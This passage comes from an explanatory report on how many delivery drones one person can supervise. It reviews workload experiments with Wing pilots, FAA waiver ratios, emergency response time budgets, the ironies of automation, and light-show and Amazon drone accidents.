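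Automation can also shorten the interactions that still need a person. In *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, Sadler, Chandarana and colleagues (2022) simulated unexpected airspace closures that forced several delivery drones to change route at the same time. When software helped with the new routes, pilots responded faster, chose more efficient routes and reported a much lower workload. They nearly always avoided the closed area even without this help. Because of the pandemic, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who operated the controls, so the response times may not match those of a real control room.

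### A logarithmic model

Researchers at Oregon State University worked with Wing to study what limits the number of drones a person can supervise. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) compared the measured workload of Wing pilots with predictions from a modelling tool called IMPRINT Pro. The tool normally adds the same workload for every extra drone, so it would predict that monitoring 90 drones is three times as much work as monitoring 30.

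The researchers thought this was unrealistic for drones that fly themselves. The supervisor mainly scans a display, and they expected scanning to become more efficient as the number of drones grew. They therefore used a logarithmic formula:

w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload, n is the number of drones, and a is the workload of monitoring one drone. The rate r sets how quickly workload grows, and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers set r to 0.5, based on a military project with robot swarms and an earlier project by ASSURE, an FAA-funded research alliance.

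| Drones | Workload if each drone adds the same amount | Workload in the logarithmic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 30 | 2.70 |
| 90 | 90 | 3.25 |
| 300 | 300 | 3.85 |

*Workload as a multiple of monitoring one drone, with r = 0.5.*

Going from 30 drones to 90 raises the predicted workload by about 20%. Every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 50 drones to 100 adds as much as going from one to two.

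The formula covers only monitoring. The researchers added the work of dealing with crewed aircraft and bad weather separately. They also assumed that workload rises in proportion to the time needed to search the display, which may not be true if the supervisor doesn't need to find every drone.

### Six pilots at Wing

Seven trained Wing pilots took part in the experiment, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The remaining six had held their current jobs for between one month and four and a half years. They worked in a Wing training facility and supervised simulated deliveries over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas-Fort Worth.

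Each pilot had two monitors. The left one showed Wing's drones and a weather report, and the right one showed crewed aircraft and a chat window. The pilots did not steer the drones, but they could pause the system to stop new departures. In their real job they can also order a drone to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left this command out.

The pilots completed two one-hour trials on the same day. In the first, three pilots had 10 launch sites and an average of 27 drones in the air, while the other three had 24 launch sites and an average of 31 drones. In the second, all six had 24 launch sites and an average of 76 drones.

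Every trial had six ten-minute blocks in the same order. Three blocks of routine flying alternated with three that had one crewed aircraft near the drones, then two, then bad weather. The researchers designed the encounters so that pilots had to watch the crewed aircraft but could continue deliveries. Pilots had to pause deliveries for the bad weather.

Sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. An algorithm converted the data into a workload score from 0 to 100, where a score below 20 means underload and a score of 60 or more means overload.

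| Measure | 27 drones, 10 sites | 31 drones, 24 sites | 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted workload | 77.8 | 77.8 | 91.8 |
| Measured workload | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The model predicted overload in all three conditions, but the measured averages were less than half of the overload threshold. The pilots' own ratings were even lower, averaging 18.4. They rated seven kinds of effort from 1 to 7, and the lowest possible total converts to 14.3 on this scale, so they chose the bottom rating most of the time.

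The model also overestimated how much adding drones would increase workload. It predicted an 18% rise between the low-traffic and high-traffic trials, but measured workload hardly changed. Extrapolating its predictions for routine flying to smaller numbers of drones puts the start of overload below 20, so every condition in the experiment would have overloaded the operator. Adams and colleagues attribute the errors to the modelling tool and the lack of accurate workload models for this kind of job.

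Some of the gap between predicted and measured workload may come from a difference in scales. With two crewed aircraft nearby, the model predicted workloads of 102 and 119, but the measured score cannot exceed 100. A predicted 60 may therefore not represent the same workload as a measured 60. This doesn't affect the finding that measured workload stayed flat across the three conditions, because the researchers measured all three in the same way.

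### What the pilots were watching

The eye-tracking data may explain why the number of drones mattered so little. Of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays, 71% went to the map of crewed aircraft and 24% to Wing's own drones. They were mostly checking whether a helicopter or light aircraft might come too close. Adding delivery drones on the other monitor did not increase the number of crewed aircraft on this map.

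The pilots also clicked, zoomed and consulted their manuals less often when there were more drones, averaging 206 such actions per trial compared with 263 in the low-traffic trials. They seemed to take more of these actions when there were more launch sites. The three pilots with 24 sites and few drones took nearly twice as many as the three with 10 sites. But individual pilots ranged from 83 to 548 actions per trial, so the difference may only reflect who was in each group.

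To test situation awareness, the researchers asked three questions in every ten-minute block.

| Question | 27 drones | 31 drones | 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft in the outer ring is the most erratic? | 94.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Do you expect to change the system's status in the next three minutes? | 88.9% | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| Do you expect the system's operability to change in the next two minutes? | 94.4% | 88.9% | 94.4% |

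*Share of correct answers.*

These scores are high, but the questions were easy to get right. When no crewed aircraft required attention, the researchers accepted the name of any aircraft on the map as an answer to the first question. The right answer to the other two was "no" in every block if the pilot had paused deliveries in bad weather. A pilot who named any visible aircraft, always answered "no" and never reacted to the weather would still have got at least 14 of the 18 questions right, or 78%.

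### The missed weather change

The most worrying result came from the low-traffic trials, in the weather block. About two minutes in, a researcher replaced the weather report with one showing stronger winds. More than two minutes later, four of the six pilots answered the question about the system's status incorrectly. Three of them were still wrong on the last question, more than five minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues attribute these errors to pilots not noticing the weather change or not acting on it.

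The change was easy to miss. The report was a line of coded text, and in the published example only the time and the wind changed. The wind went from "16012KT" to "17022KT" (12 to 22 knots). Wing's pilots normally use live weather tools, but the researchers could not put false weather into those, so they showed the text on a slide. Pilots might react faster with the real tools.

The researchers had told all but the first two pilots roughly when to expect an update. A low workload did not guarantee that the pilots would notice it. Only about 5% of their time viewing the displays went to the weather report, so an alarm would probably have helped more than a smaller fleet.

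The same delay affects more drones when the fleet is larger. If each flight lasts six minutes and the pilot takes five minutes to notice the wind, a fleet with 29 drones in the air launches about 24 more in that time, and a fleet with 76 in the air launches about 63 more. The pilot's workload may be the same in both cases, but the larger fleet has many more drones flying in bad weather.

### Does the study debunk the older theory?

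Results from Adams and colleagues show that more drones on a screen need not mean more work, at least for Wing's pilots during routine flying. An older theory, which they trace to research on ground robots in the early 2010s, holds that people perform worse as they become responsible for more robots. Adams and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "debunk" it.

The high-traffic trial always came second, so practice could have made that hour easier and hidden any extra work caused by the additional drones. Many pilots said their workload felt higher at the start of the first trial because they did not know what to expect. The researchers also credit learning for the better reactions to the weather in the second trial.

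The measurements are compatible with this. Between the first and last routine blocks, workload in the low-traffic trials fell from 32 to 25 with 10 launch sites and from 34 to 25 with 24 sites. In the high-traffic trial it fell only from 31 to 28, so workload in the last routine block was slightly higher with more drones. The difference is well within the normal variation between measurements, but a study that gave half the pilots the high-traffic trial first could have shown whether it was real.

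The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that six pilots gave them an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They did find a very small but statistically reliable increase in workload with more drones when two crewed aircraft were nearby. The simulator also produced an average of 90 drones in the first week of high-traffic trials and only 62 in the second, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Workload was similar in both weeks, which supports their conclusion, although different pilots took part in each.

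Wing provided the pilots, the simulator and the facility, and would benefit if regulators allowed each person to supervise more drones. Funding came through the Universities Space Research Association, a non-profit research organisation. Wing's involvement made the experiment realistic, since outside researchers would struggle to recruit trained delivery pilots. However, another company's pilots might get different results.

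A more serious limitation is that the number of problems did not grow with the number of drones. Pilots had the same schedule of crewed aircraft and bad weather in every trial. No drone needed an emergency landing, and pilots did not have to talk to launch-site staff. In real operations, 76 drones would have about two and a half times as many battery faults and lost connections as 30 drones of the same type. The experiment mainly tested whether a larger fleet is harder to supervise when nothing goes wrong with the drones themselves.

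Adams and colleagues planned a second phase with conditions they did expect to affect performance, such as the size of the area, how densely the drones fly and how much the terrain varies. They do not appear to have published any results from it.

### Four aircraft over a wildfire

Another simulation by Adams's group shows how hard it can be to supervise even a small fleet. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes pilots who each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire. An "air boss" coordinated the aircraft and gave instructions by radio. The pilot had to select the right aircraft, enter the command and confirm it aloud, while listening to the crews of other aircraft in the area. There was no control tower, so the pilot also had to keep the four aircraft clear of other traffic.

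The pilots managed all four drones successfully even in complex situations, but they performed worse when other aircraft entered the area, especially when two arrived at the same time from distant locations. The university does not report how many pilots took part or how much their performance fell.

Fan-out explains the difficulty better here than it does for delivery drones, because each aircraft regularly needs individual attention. If each aircraft needed a 20-second instruction every two minutes, four aircraft would keep the pilot busy two-thirds of the time before any others appeared.

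In Wing's high-traffic trial, the two crewed aircraft were also far apart. Pilots looked at the four displays for about 7% longer in total than when there was only one crewed aircraft, but their measured workload did not rise. The Wing pilots only had to decide whether to pause deliveries, whereas a wildfire pilot had to change an aircraft's path while the air boss was talking.

Adams presented the Wing results to a NASA working group in July 2025. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) includes her broader conclusion that communication requirements affect workload and performance more than the number of aircraft does. The wildfire simulation fits this explanation. DroneLife's *NASA Working Group Targets Autonomous Multi-Aircraft UAS Operations* (2026) presents the same conclusion as research from the meeting, but the source appears to be Adams's talk, so the article isn't independent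 evidence.

Adams had earlier studied people who commanded swarms of about 100 ground and air robots at military training sites. Their workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, she told DroneDJ, and they still completed their missions. Supervising 76 delivery drones, by contrast, never overloaded Wing's pilots. An hourly average could hide short peaks in workload, which matter more for safety than the average does.

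### When the fleet changes size

The number of drones in the air also changes during the day. A supervisor might have 20 before lunch, 60 at noon and 30 an hour later. Hunt and colleagues recruited 34 participants online to test how people respond to such changes. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload.

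In the first study, 16 people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two drones at a time. People generally reported the same workload or less after a small increase than when the swarm size had not changed, and the same or more after a small decrease. The researchers suggest that a gradual increase helps people adjust, while some of the effort from a larger swarm persists after it shrinks.

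In the second study, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that grew or shrank by up to 16 drones. The workload pattern appeared again when the swarm changed by four drones, but weakened with larger changes. People were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight drones and more accurate after it shrank by eight. Several participants described large increases as stressful.

A delivery company could apply this by increasing a supervisor's fleet gradually instead of assigning 30 drones at once, but the evidence for doing so is limited. The participants were not pilots, and each clip was far shorter than a delivery flight. Unlike Wing's pilots, they also had to keep track of individual drones. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone, and that real supervisors would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

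### Sharing a fleet

In 1:N operation, one person supervises N aircraft. In m:N operation, a team of m people shares N aircraft and can pass them from one person to another. Three supervisors with 90 drones have the same ratio as one supervisor with 30, but they can help each other when something goes wrong.

Under a concept from NASA's Langley Research Center, one operator takes over an "unhealthy" aircraft, meaning one with a problem, and can concentrate on it, according to Aptima's summary. If a drone over Dallas reports a failing motor, for example, one supervisor could guide it to a safe landing site while a colleague looked after the supervisor's other 29 drones.

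Sharing drones among supervisors can greatly reduce waiting when problems occur at random. In the earlier example, a supervisor with 240 drones was busy a tenth of the time, and about one request in ten had to wait. If three such supervisors shared all 720 drones and any of them could answer any request, fewer than one request in 200 would have to wait.

This calculation assumes that a handover takes no time. In practice, the new supervisor first has to understand what the drone is doing, as anyone does when automation suddenly needs help. Sharing also doesn't help much when a storm affects all 720 drones and every supervisor is busy at once.

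Adding operators can even make supervision worse. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, told the NASA group that going from one operator to two had caused confusion in some operations where the roles were less clearly defined. For example, two supervisors might each assume the other is dealing with a failing motor and leave it unattended.

The m:N Working Group brings together government, industry and universities to identify what m:N operations need and to advise regulators and standards organisations. NASA sponsors it, and Aptima, a company that studies how people work with automation, runs its meetings. By February 2026 it had renamed itself the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Commercial UAV News reports that it no longer focuses solely on the ratio of operators to aircraft. One of its five subgroups is working on how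 remote crews should divide tasks and hand over aircraft, and another is developing ways to measure workload, performance and safety.

Aptima's Samantha Emerson, who leads the company's work for NASA, told DroneLife that the limit also depends on the surrounding air traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role. Someone supervising 40 drones over one suburb may need to check one weather report and watch one hospital helipad. If the drones were spread over four cities, the supervisor could have to check four weather reports and watch for different helicopters in each city.

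### Approved ratios

American rules for small drones normally allow one person to fly only one at a time. Flying more requires a waiver from the FAA (*GURU*, 2026). The number of drones per person that the FAA has approved and European regulators have accepted varies widely.

| Operation | Drones per pilot | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hylio, farm spraying, 2024 | 3 | No visual observer needed |
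| Las Vegas police, September 2025 | 4 | Typically below 200 feet or close to a structure |
| Wing, from September 2025 | 100 | Visual observers; no paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight |
| Manna, from August 2026 | 10 | Pilot in the area; maximum height of 210 feet; no paid deliveries |
| Typical European operations, 2025 | 4 | Limit depends on expected workload, including emergencies |

The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) covers Hylio's farm drones, which weigh more than 55 pounds each. The figure for the Las Vegas police comes from *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones. Skydio adds that the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and that 12 more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, received theirs after the FAA simplified the process.

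Four is far fewer than Wing's 100, but police pilots do more with each drone. They may watch live video of a suspect, change the drone's position, or send a second drone to replace one that is low on battery. Skydio's software lets a pilot pause all the drones, lower them or send them home with one click, but the pilot must still decide which part of a crime scene to look at.

Hately said that some European operators had reached ten drones per pilot beyond visual line of sight. He also described a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, with four observers and a project manager. That is 300 drones per pilot, three times as many as Wing's waiver allows. But drones in a light show follow a rehearsed programme over one site, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many delivery drones one pilot could supervise across a city.

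In Europe, the limit allows for the workload of emergencies as well as routine flying. This is better than basing the ratio on average workload, because a supervisor who can comfortably handle 50 drones in normal flight may not cope if two of them fail at once. The FAA takes a similar approach. Its representative, Tim Beglau, told the working group that the agency looks at how people and systems handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely a person must monitor each aircraft.

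Several of the FAA's conditions are meant to stop one drone's failure from affecting the whole fleet. The *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* for Manna requires every drone to have an independent system that can end its flight safely if the main controls fail. It also requires that a fault in one drone not affect the others, and that the control station alert the pilot to problems such as a lost connection or a drone leaving its geofence. Wing's waiver has similar requirements.

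American delivery companies make ordinary paid deliveries under separate rules for air carriers, with exemptions from the parts written for crewed aircraft, so neither waiver shows how many drones one person supervises during those deliveries. Beglau said in July 2025 that seven companies were delivering this way.

Wing's 1:100 ratio also counts only the pilot, not the visual observers. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) requires enough observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around each drone and warn the pilot about other aircraft. In the Oregon State experiment, watching for other aircraft was the pilots' main task. If each observer could see two miles in every direction, covering the experiment's 740 square miles would take at least 59 observers.

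## When automation needs a person: emergencies, time and practice

Automated drone traffic needs people most when something has gone wrong. An operator may then have less than a minute to act and may not have handled a similar event for years. How much the operator can do depends largely on what the company and the designers arranged beforehand.

### Five kinds of emergency

The table shows a typical arrangement for five events that can call a person in. The details differ between systems.

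| Event | What the drone does by itself | What a person can still change | What has to be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost command link | Follows a programmed course | The routes of other traffic | A course that supervisors and controllers know |
| Drone leaves its plan | Turns back or lands | The routes of other traffic, and the drone's own if the link works | Safe landing places and a rule for ending the flight |
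| UTM service fails | Continues on its last accepted plan | New departures, and which flights to end early | Another way to reach other operators |
| Sudden weather | Tries to hold its route, then returns or lands | When to stop departures and bring the fleet home | A wind limit with an alarm |
| Unannounced crewed aircraft | Detects it and moves away | An area closure, if there is time | A rule for which way drones move |

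When the link is lost, nobody on the ground can command the drone, however much time they have. In *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues conclude that the drone has to keep itself clear of other aircraft, while people can only warn other pilots and move traffic out of its way. People can do this well only if they know where the drone is going. Military Aerospace likewise says that controllers have to take into account the course programmed into a large drone. A supervisor can find a delivery drone's path on a map if it always flies straight home after losing its link, but may have to keep three landing sites clear if the drone chooses among them.

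When a drone leaves its flight plan, an automatic response that doesn't suit the location can make it more dangerous. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) describes light-show drones that turned back automatically if they crossed their geofence. If a drone stayed outside, its motors shut down and it fell. Dropping a drone may be acceptable over a harbour that boats have been told to avoid, but not over a shopping street.

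Amazon's delivery drones can respond more gently, by landing automatically. In November 2025, one did so after clipping an overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). Video appears to show it descending slowly. But a drone can land this way only if it can still fly. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* describes another Amazon drone that hit a cable near Detroit as it lifted off after a delivery. It lost a propeller, wobbled out of control and crashed onto the neighbour's garage. In either case, a supervisor could probably have done little once the drone had touched the cable.

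A failed UTM service can be hard to notice because the drones may keep flying normally. If flights last six minutes, a company can hold new departures, let current flights finish, and have all its drones down within six minutes. The danger is that conditions change in that time, for example if an area closes and the drones don't receive the notice.

### A time budget

In a hypothetical example, an unannounced helicopter is flying towards a drone at 60 metres per second (about 134 miles per hour). The system detects it 5 kilometres away, so it will arrive in 83 seconds. The drone flies at 15 metres per second and needs 33 seconds to move 500 metres out of the way. That leaves 50 seconds for a person to notice the alert, decide what to do and transmit a command.

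For a helicopter detected at a distance of D metres, the person's time in seconds is:

time left = D/60 − 500/15

| Distance at the alert | Helicopter arrives in | Drone needs | Left for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 83 seconds | 33 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 4 km | 67 seconds | 33 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 3 km | 50 seconds | 33 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 2 km | 33 seconds | 33 seconds | None |
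| 1 km | 17 seconds | 33 seconds | None (17 seconds short) |

Each kilometre of delay leaves the supervisor about 17 seconds less to decide, and at a distance of 2 kilometres even an instant decision would only just be in time. If an ambulance helicopter takes off from a hospital a kilometre away, the supervisor cannot act in time.

Even 50 seconds is optimistic. If the supervisor must first finish a 30-second task, only 20 seconds remain. If five drones are in the way and each needs its own 10-second command, sending the commands takes all 50 seconds, leaving no time to notice the problem or decide what to do. The calculation also assumes that the helicopter's reported position is up to date and that the drone doesn't have to turn around first.

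If the alert may come late, the response has to be automatic or agreed in advance. Drones could start to leave the helicopter's path as soon as the system detects it, and the supervisor could then cancel the move for any that don't need it. If the supervisor is slow to cancel, some parcels arrive a few minutes late, whereas a slow supervisor could cause a collision if the drones had to wait for a command. Designers would also have to plan the exits, since twenty drones leaving an area together could get in each other's way.

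Sakakeeny and colleagues describe a similar shift for large remotely piloted aircraft. When each pilot has one aircraft, the controller can resolve distant conflicts, the pilot must resolve closer ones, and the aircraft must resolve the closest by itself. When each pilot has several, the pilot takes over the distant conflicts because replies to the controller would be too slow, and software on the ground takes the closer ones. This is a framework, not an experiment, and it doesn't specify the point at which relying on the pilot stops being safe. In the example above, that point is somewhere beyond 2 kilometres.

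### Emergencies at Rotterdam

In October 2022, Dutch and German researchers measured how long people need to respond when a drone has a problem. The work was another part of AURA, the EU project behind the Valencia experiment. In *On the Impact of UAS Contingencies on ATC Operations in Shared Airspace*, Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues describe a simulation of Rotterdam's airport with 29 arrivals and departures an hour. One controller worked in the tower, and another directed aircraft on their way to and from the airport. An airspace manager received requests for extra airspace for drones in trouble and discussed them with the controllers by intercom and on a shared display.

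The drones had four kinds of problem:

- An inspection drone broke down on the runway.
- A passenger on an air taxi fell ill, and the taxi had to land at the airport.
- A drone inspecting a motorway had a system failure and had to leave its planned area.
- A search-and-rescue mission needed a route through airspace that crewed aircraft were using.

For the runway inspection, the researchers flew a real drone at a German test site and shifted its position data so that it appeared at Rotterdam.

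When there was time to negotiate, the manager and the controllers took about one to two minutes to assess a request and agree on it. The controllers then needed a few more minutes to prepare. The time budget allows the person 50 seconds for everything. A one-minute discussion would fit only if the system detected the helicopter 5.6 kilometres away, and a two-minute discussion would require detection at 9.2 kilometres.

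The comparison is rough because the Rotterdam controllers moved crewed aircraft to make room for drones, while the drone in the example makes room for a helicopter. The few extra minutes may therefore not apply. If several people had to agree, the discussion would still take time, possibly more than in the simulation, where the researchers assumed the drone side would accept any change.

In the emergencies, the manager had no time to negotiate and had to activate the new airspace immediately. Teutsch and colleagues conclude that the system should send such requests straight to the affected controllers. The controllers also wanted the software to offer the manager a few complete options, so nobody had to adjust heights, times and shapes during a contingency.

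For less urgent problems, the manager seemed to help a little. In the comparison runs, which had no manager, drone fleet managers telephoned the controllers instead. Average ratings for situation awareness were slightly better with the manager, and workload was similar or slightly lower. This is a much weaker result than the large reduction in workload that Janisch and colleagues say Teutsch and others found in experiments. Practice could explain some of the improvement, because the runs with and without the manager took place on different days and the researchers did not balance their order.

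The controllers always maintained the required separation, based on distances the researchers had assumed were safe. But they did not know what a drone in trouble would do, or whether it would stay inside its new airspace. This uncertainty lowered the confidence of the controller handling arrivals and departures, who had to keep aircraft away from that airspace.

An airport might have one person do both jobs at quiet times to save money. A collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows why that needs care. WTOP News' *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, listed the controllers' degraded performance among the causes. The tower had combined two positions without a process for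 assessing the risk, and the controller did not give either crew a safety alert.

No drone was involved, and the board also blamed a helicopter route that ran too close to the runway approach, so we cannot tell from the accident how much difference the combined positions made. The helicopter crew had confirmed that they could see the airliner, but they may have been looking at another aircraft. A tower that combined the controller and airspace manager jobs would need a rule for when to separate them again, preferably before traffic became heavy.

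### Too many ways to respond

People also need to know which response is right. During NASA's drone traffic tests, researchers studied the crews as well as the software. *Human-system interaction issues and proposed solutions to promote successful maturation* (Wolter, Martin and Jobe, 2020) reviewed four rounds of flights between 2016 and 2019, using 636 survey responses, 64 group discussions and observations of more than 180 flight sessions. The last round included an approaching weather front, a failed service supplier and several drones with communication or navigation problems.

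Crews often had no set procedure for such events. A drone in trouble could land immediately, fly straight back or retrace its route, and its crew could choose whether to reserve new airspace for the return. Crews had time to decide in open country, but over a city they had less time, with more drones nearby and more buildings to avoid.

One participant said the team always declined requests to change its plan and always accepted requests to share airspace where routes crossed. This shortcut saves time, but if two companies both refuse to replan, neither drone moves. The rule works only if the companies agree on it.

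Experience in aviation helped crews fill the gaps. In the earlier rounds, the pilots in command were also qualified to fly crewed aircraft, but one site in 2019 trained people who were not pilots to run a fleet. These trainees did not always understand messages of two or three words and had no time to look them up. They also could not fall back on standard aviation procedures, and they sometimes missed the safety implications of a response. A delivery company that recruits supervisors from outside aviation would need to teach them what the messages mean, the standard procedures, and how their responses affect safety.

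Crews also had trouble with the number of messages. One participant received more than 80 requests to negotiate, with little information about each, but said that more detail would have been too much. Crews ignored some messages because they looked like duplicates, and missed others because newer ones covered them up. Some systems measured height from the ground and others from sea level, so the network rejected flights that the crews had expected to fit one above the other. The crews then had to sort out the problem by talking to each other, which UTM was supposed to make unnecessary.

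These findings are good evidence of where crews had difficulty, but not of how often they would have it in regular service, because NASA designed the flights to test the software and the survey questions changed between rounds. American delivery companies now exchange plans automatically every day, so supervisors should see far fewer negotiation requests. But better software for routine conflicts does not determine what a crew should do when a drone fails over a city.

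### The ironies of automation

Procedures can only cover events that somebody has foreseen, and people have to handle the rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the others, which tend to be the hardest part of the job. Because software does the everyday work, people get less practice for the day they have to take over.

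They also know less about the current situation. Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about industrial plants, noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. A fleet supervisor responding to an alarm might have to build the same understanding in 50 seconds.

As drones become more reliable, supervisors get even less practice with emergencies. Amazon makes nearly 6,000 drone flights a day, according to Mint. Suppose one flight in 100,000 has an emergency that needs a supervisor. The company would have one about every 17 days, and if it had 50 supervisors, each would handle one every 2.3 years on average. If engineers made these emergencies ten times rarer, that would become 23 years, and many supervisors would never see one. The public would be much safer overall, but the supervisor who had to handle an emergency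 would have no experience of one.

Bainbridge also drew on older research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. This research suggested that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing changes. There is still little evidence from drone supervision. Several Wing pilots missed a change in the weather, but neither the Wing trials nor the Valencia scenarios lasted much longer than an hour, so they did not test the much harder task of supervising drones through a quiet eight-hour shift.

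Skill loss will probably take a different form here than in an airline cockpit. Many fleet supervisors never steer their drones, so they have no steering skill to lose, but they can still forget how to use a rarely needed command or fail to recognise when to stop the whole fleet. Some may never have learned these things, like the novice crews in NASA's tests. Tower controllers are better placed because they direct crewed aircraft every day, but this does not give them practice with a drone that has left its plan.

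Simulator training should work well for failures that the company can predict. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general strategies. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions don't fit. The NASA crews clearly needed better procedures, but a supervisor who has practised only those procedures may not know what to do when two failures happen together.

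### Five hundred drones over Melbourne

The clearest official investigation of human supervision examined a light show in Melbourne on 14 July 2023. A pilot launched 500 drones over the harbour in strong wind, and 427 ended up in the water, but nobody was hurt.

The drones could fly safely in winds of up to 8 metres per second (15.6 knots). Before launch, the pilot measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level but did not check the wind at the height of the show. Since a software update, the control screen had displayed the wind affecting the drones in flight, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew about this display, and it gave no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit.

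| Time after the launch command | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The displayed wind reached the limit |
| 20 seconds | It was above the limit, at 9.9 metres per second |
| 56 seconds | The drones started moving towards the show area |
| 88 seconds | The pilot ordered them to hold position but had not selected any drones |
| 93 seconds | A second order reached the drones that were still connected |
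| 135 to 155 seconds | The control station lost contact with almost 400 drones |

The pilot had 36 seconds between the second wind reading and the start of the move over the harbour. After that, the wind rose to 18.5 metres per second, and the pilot had no good command left to give. The drones received the order to hold position, but their motors could not hold them against the wind and keep them in the air at the same time. Ordering the whole swarm home would probably have caused many collisions, because the drones had no sensors to avoid each other.

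The ATSB found that lack of practice had added to the pilot's workload. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, had flown only one show in the previous six months and admitted to being "rusty", so the pilot did some of the copilot's work, including dealing with the client. The pilot also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes before the launch moving the show's flight paths away from a boat's mast, with help over the phone. Someone familiar with the software and the site could have done this in about five minutes.

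This case is some of the best available evidence that lack of practice can matter in drone supervision, but it does not clearly show skill loss. The copilot had never had much experience, with 17 training flights in all. The pilot was also under pressure, because the harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes and senior managers had travelled to watch. The investigators could not determine whether an alarm would have helped. The company now tests the wind with single drones and requires the crew to decide at fixed points in the launch sequence whether to continue.

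### An experienced pilot in Orlando

In December 2024, a drone at a light show in Orlando hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. The pilot was well practised, having worked on about 300 shows in three years, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026), which reports the NTSB's final findings. But the show area was 59 feet out of place, towards the audience, and the pilot had not updated the geofence before take-off.

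According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the drones also took off without the file containing their final flight paths. They rose unevenly and began to collide. The one that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute.

The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show. Pausing it would have taken several steps, and the pilot thought bringing the drones back early could create new dangers. Continuing may have been the right decision with the tools available. The best opportunity to prevent the accident came before take-off, and the pilot later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have been enough. The company now requires a second certified pilot at every show, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones.

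Light shows leave much less room for error than deliveries. The Melbourne drones flew about 1.5 metres apart, and a show has a fixed start time and a waiting crowd. The share of drones lost in these accidents therefore does not predict what would happen to a delivery fleet. Problems with shows have continued, and the ATSB (2026) is investigating the loss of 89 drones at a display over Sydney Harbour in May 2026.

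### Seven minutes in Arizona

A delivery accident in Tolleson, Arizona, left much more time. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same construction crane about nine minutes apart. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records, Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from a rooftop at about 6:58 a.m. and found no obstacles. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday.

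The crane operator felt the first impact at 9:49 and stopped work to inspect the damage. The second drone left Amazon's depot at 9:56 and hit the crane at 9:58.

Seven minutes is more than eight times as long as the person has in the helicopter example. A supervisor who knew about the first crash could have kept the second drone on the ground. But the investigators' account does not establish when Amazon's staff learned of the first crash or what they knew about its cause, so it does not show that a supervisor made a mistake. Amazon briefly paused its Arizona service after the collisions, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

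A simple rule could have given the supervisor time to find out what had happened. If a drone unexpectedly stops reporting its position, software could hold every departure on the same route until a person releases them. A faulty radio would sometimes delay deliveries needlessly, but the supervisor would not have to discover the crane before the next drone was due to take off.

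## What the system must show its human supervisors

When a delivery drone suddenly turns off its route, its supervisor has to decide whether to step in. Besides the drone's position, the supervisor needs to know where it is going, what limits where it can fly, why it turned and what it will probably do next. In the Delft experiments, tower controllers could see the drones' planned routes, but the software still sometimes turned a drone in a direction they did not expect.

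Transparency is how much of this information a system shows. More transparency is not always better, because the supervisor has to read everything shown, sometimes with less than a minute to act.

### One rerouted drone

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, distinguish two main kinds of transparency. Operational transparency shows what a decision means for the traffic, such as where the drone will fly and how close it will come to other aircraft. Engineering transparency shows how the algorithm reached the decision. Zou and Borst also describe domain transparency, which shows limits such as battery range. It belongs to both kinds because these limits restrict both the drone and the algorithm's search.

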